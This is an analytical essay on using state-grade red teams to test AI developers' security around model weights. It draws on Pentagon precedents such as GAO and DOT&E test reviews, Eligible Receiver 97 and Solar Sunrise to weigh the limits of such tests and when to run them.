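The Pentagon has tested its own weapons this way for years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a review by Congress's audit office, examined tests from 2012 to 2017. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. Officials said a determined adversary could spend months or years. Because time was short, testers looked for the easiest way in and did not explore other weaknesses. One team could not attack a contractor's corporate network that the weapon relied on, and another could not use classified networks. None of the tests GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts.

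Most of these restrictions make a pass less meaningful, but they don't weaken a successful break-in as evidence, since a real attacker would have at least as much freedom as the red team.

| How the test differs | Effect on the result | What would partly make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks or months instead of a year or more | Misses slow methods, such as getting a spy hired | Start with an employee's login |
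| Smaller team and budget | Finds the easiest route and may miss others | Hand over designs and source code |
| No bribery or extortion | Doesn't show whether staff would give in | Have a willing employee play the insider |
| Suppliers' networks off limits | Leaves a possible route untested | Start with the access a supplier has |
| Defenders know the date | Makes detection look better than it is | Tell only a small control team |
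| Testers keep back their best tools | A pass may show only that lesser tools failed | Grant the access those tools would win |

A test could also exaggerate the danger. Testers have permission, so they can take more risks than a real spy service, which worries about getting caught. A careless team's break-in could therefore mislead if the company's defenders would have caught a real intruder who was just as easy to detect. But GAO describes a test in which the team deliberately made its activity easy to detect and still nobody noticed.

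A test should also record what the defenders saw. In one of the Pentagon's tests, the alarm system correctly flagged the intruders, but the operators had learned to ignore it because it was always red. In another, testers rebooted a weapon system and the operators suspected nothing because it often crashed. A developer could fix problems like these even if it couldn't yet keep out a state's hackers.

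How quickly a red team breaks in is a less useful measure. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, but a Pentagon test official told GAO that the difference between a few hours and a few days means little against an attacker who has months. By the same reasoning, holding out for nine weeks should give a developer little reassurance.

### What granted access does to the result

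Some Pentagon officials complained that the tests were unrealistic because the testers received more information and access than a real adversary would have. Testing organisations and NSA officials dismissed this complaint, telling GAO that real adversaries don't face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra help lets a test come closer to a moderate or advanced threat.

A pass is stronger evidence if the red team starts with an engineer's login than if it starts from the public internet. If the team still can't reach the weights, a spy who has to steal that login first should do no better by the same route. White-box access also strengthens a pass, since a team that has read the source code is less likely to miss a flaw merely for lack of time.

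The officials who complained had a stronger case about break-ins. If a team given a login reaches the weights 50% of the time, and a foreign service could steal such a login 20% of the time, the whole attack would work 10% of the time (0.5 × 0.2). The test measures only the team's success rate once it has a login, and someone would still have to estimate the chance of stealing one. A developer that reported only "the testers reached our weights" would make its security look worse than it was.

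Giving testers access also can't simulate every method they are forbidden to use, so some gaps would remain however many tests a developer passed. An employee who plays the insider shows what a bribed engineer could take, but not how many engineers would accept a bribe. Similarly, giving testers a login can't simulate an attack through a chip that someone tampered with at the factory.

The US government might also be unable to supply a team strong enough to make a pass convincing. In 2015, DOT&E reported that private companies had been hiring away members of the Pentagon's red teams. In its report for 2018, it attributed one result partly to better network defences and partly to a lack of time to prepare realistic attacks, and warned that weak imitations could leave a "false sense of confidence". In 2022, it said shortages of staff and resources still limited how well the Pentagon could test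 itself against teams imitating states. If the Pentagon can't fully imitate a state on its own networks, an AI company should be cautious about calling any test state-grade.

One remedy has been to make the attacks last longer. From 2015, US Pacific Command allowed red teams to operate against it all year round, because a brief exercise poorly imitates a persistent attacker. This also made better use of scarce testers. Year-round testing might suit an AI developer better than Nevo's separate quarterly exercises, though it would be harder to count the tests the company had passed.

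### Eligible Receiver 97

Banerjee and Aarne want their programme to copy Eligible Receiver 97, the NSA's test attack on the Pentagon. Records of the exercise support much of the credit they give it, but the test was narrower than their comparison suggests.

The exercise took place in June 1997, without warning to the defenders. According to *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018), a history based on declassified documents, NSA staff played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba that were trying to force a change in US policy. In one of the exercise's three parts, the attackers targeted power grids and emergency phone lines in eight American cities. In another, they targeted the military's communications, first at Pacific Command and then at the Pentagon and elsewhere. The third part involved physical attacks, including hostage-taking and the mock hijacking of a real ship.

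The intrusions into military computers were real, but Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* describes the attack on the power grids and phone lines as a tabletop game. *Defense Exercises Test U.S. Ability to Deter Cyber Attack* (Ellis, 1998) reports part of the script, which an NSA official described at a congressional briefing. The team wrote an internet message saying that the 911 emergency number had a problem, expecting worried people to overload it by calling to check.

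Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan, the NSA's director, told senators that the agency's team was restricted to publicly available tools and information and obeyed US law. In the hearing record, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Cyber Attack* (1998), he added that the exercise was not a "full-scale, state-of-the-art" campaign and that a sophisticated adversary could bring better tools and more time. His written testimony, *Vulnerabilities of the National Information Infrastructure* (1998), concluded that fewer than thirty people with little money could do considerable damage to poorly protected systems. A group that size is larger than the team in a typical OC3 operation and far smaller than the team in an OC4 one.

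Even so, the team got into the military's networks and seriously disrupted its ability to command its forces. Keith Abernethy, who chose the team's targets, said in an official video about the exercise that the defenders were "on the run by the third day" and that the attackers had used only about 30% of what they could have. The 30% figure is the attackers' own estimate.

### What changed after the exercise

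The initial follow-up was fast. *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a set of declassified Joint Staff slides from that summer, shows that the NSA had already given about 80% of its list of vulnerabilities to the agency that ran the Pentagon's networks and expected to finish compiling the rest by August. Technical staff were scheduled to visit several military commands between late June and early July, and the defence secretary was to be briefed on 3 July. The Joint Staff also planned to test the recommended fixes in later exercises.

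Larger changes took longer. In December 1998, about 18 months after the exercise, the Pentagon set up its first joint command for defending its networks. It was reorganised several times before it became part of Cyber Command.

The exercise probably deserves only part of the credit. In February 1998, in an incident called Solar Sunrise, two young hackers in California, directed by a teenager in Israel, broke into real military systems. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said in a briefing that the incident confirmed the findings of Eligible Receiver, that legal questions remained unresolved, and that there was still no effective warning system. Eight months after the exercise, then, some of the main problems it exposed remained, and a real attack had given the Pentagon a second reason to act. Martelle names both events as signs that the old arrangements were inadequate.

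The Pentagon also had plenty of evidence before 1997. George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, told the same Senate hearing that a defence organisation had carried out 38,000 test attacks in 1995. About 65% succeeded, and 63% went completely unnoticed. These results were far stronger statistical evidence than Eligible Receiver, which was a single exercise, but senior officials had to respond to that exercise as it happened.

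This is good evidence for Banerjee and Aarne's hope that tests will create momentum for reform. It is weaker evidence for using a state-grade team, since public tools were enough. It is weaker still as a guide to testing private companies, because the power and telephone companies were the targets most like an AI developer, and their part of the exercise was only simulated.

Some of the lessons would still apply to AI developers. The NSA official Ellis quoted said the Pentagon learned that it needed a map of its equipment and how it was all connected. The exercise also revealed confusion about whether the military or the police should respond when it was unclear who was attacking. A developer that discovered an intruder in its training cluster might be just as unsure whether to call the FBI, the NSA or its cloud provider first, and a test could reveal this without any zero-days.

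### Whether to test before the defences are ready

The case for waiting is that the scarce testers might do more good later, since a developer far below SL5 would almost certainly fail a test at that level. Banerjee and Aarne themselves say that defences against OC4 and OC5 attackers need more research before companies can rely on them.

A failed test can be very informative even when failure was almost certain, provided that the attackers explain what they did. Information theory gives a rough measure of this, in which one toss of a fair coin provides one bit of information. If the red team has a 95% chance of getting in, learning whether it succeeded provides only about 0.29 bits on average. But if there are eight equally likely routes to the weights, learning which one the team used provides 3 bits. DOT&E requires its own assessment teams to disclose fully how they found and exploited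 each weakness.

Advocates of waiting can still reasonably reply that testers tend to take the easiest route, so a state-grade team attacking a poorly defended company may find a flaw that a commercial team would have found for much less money. This is a good argument for sending the commercial team first, but not for postponing all attacks.

Until about 2014, managers of Pentagon weapons programmes tried to avoid cybersecurity assessments because they had no cybersecurity requirements to meet. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably had a whole generation of systems designed without adequate protection, and that adding it later was harder and more expensive. Some managers were confident in untested systems and cited a list of security controls as proof. A developer designing a data centre now could make the same mistake of waiting for requirements before testing, and it would be far cheaper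 to correct before the building was finished.

Some evidence also supports the claim that failed tests lead to more spending on security. In 2016, DOT&E reported that some Pentagon programmes and networks had held off its red teams for the first time, after seven years of greater attention and funding. However, the red teams were imitating attackers with limited abilities, and it is hard to separate the effect of the tests from the effect of the money. In 2020, DOT&E found that military commands which regularly trained under cyberattack were better at continuing their missions. The assessments typically cost between $400,000 and $800,000 each, less than RAND's upper budget for a single OC3 operation. The benefits therefore came from tests much cheaper than the ones Nevo proposes.

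Failing a test doesn't guarantee repairs. GAO describes one weapons programme that had fixed only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. The next test team used the same flaws to take control of the system. Managers said they had found a solution but never put it in place, and they blamed a contractor for the failure.

A pilot could provide evidence that both sides ought to accept, if the company prepared for it. Before the attack, the company would have a commercial team test its security, then give the organisers a sealed list of its known weaknesses and planned security spending. If the state-grade team found little that wasn't on the list, and the spending plan didn't change, supporters of early testing should concede that the company had learned little. If most of the critical findings were new, or the board moved money to different repairs, those who wanted to wait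 should concede that the test had been worth running even though the company was expected to fail.

A retest a year after a failed test would show whether the new security spending had any effect. If the same attack routes still worked, early testing would have produced a list of priorities but not better security. If the attackers needed more help or time than before, or the defenders noticed them sooner, the first failure would have been useful even if the company failed again.
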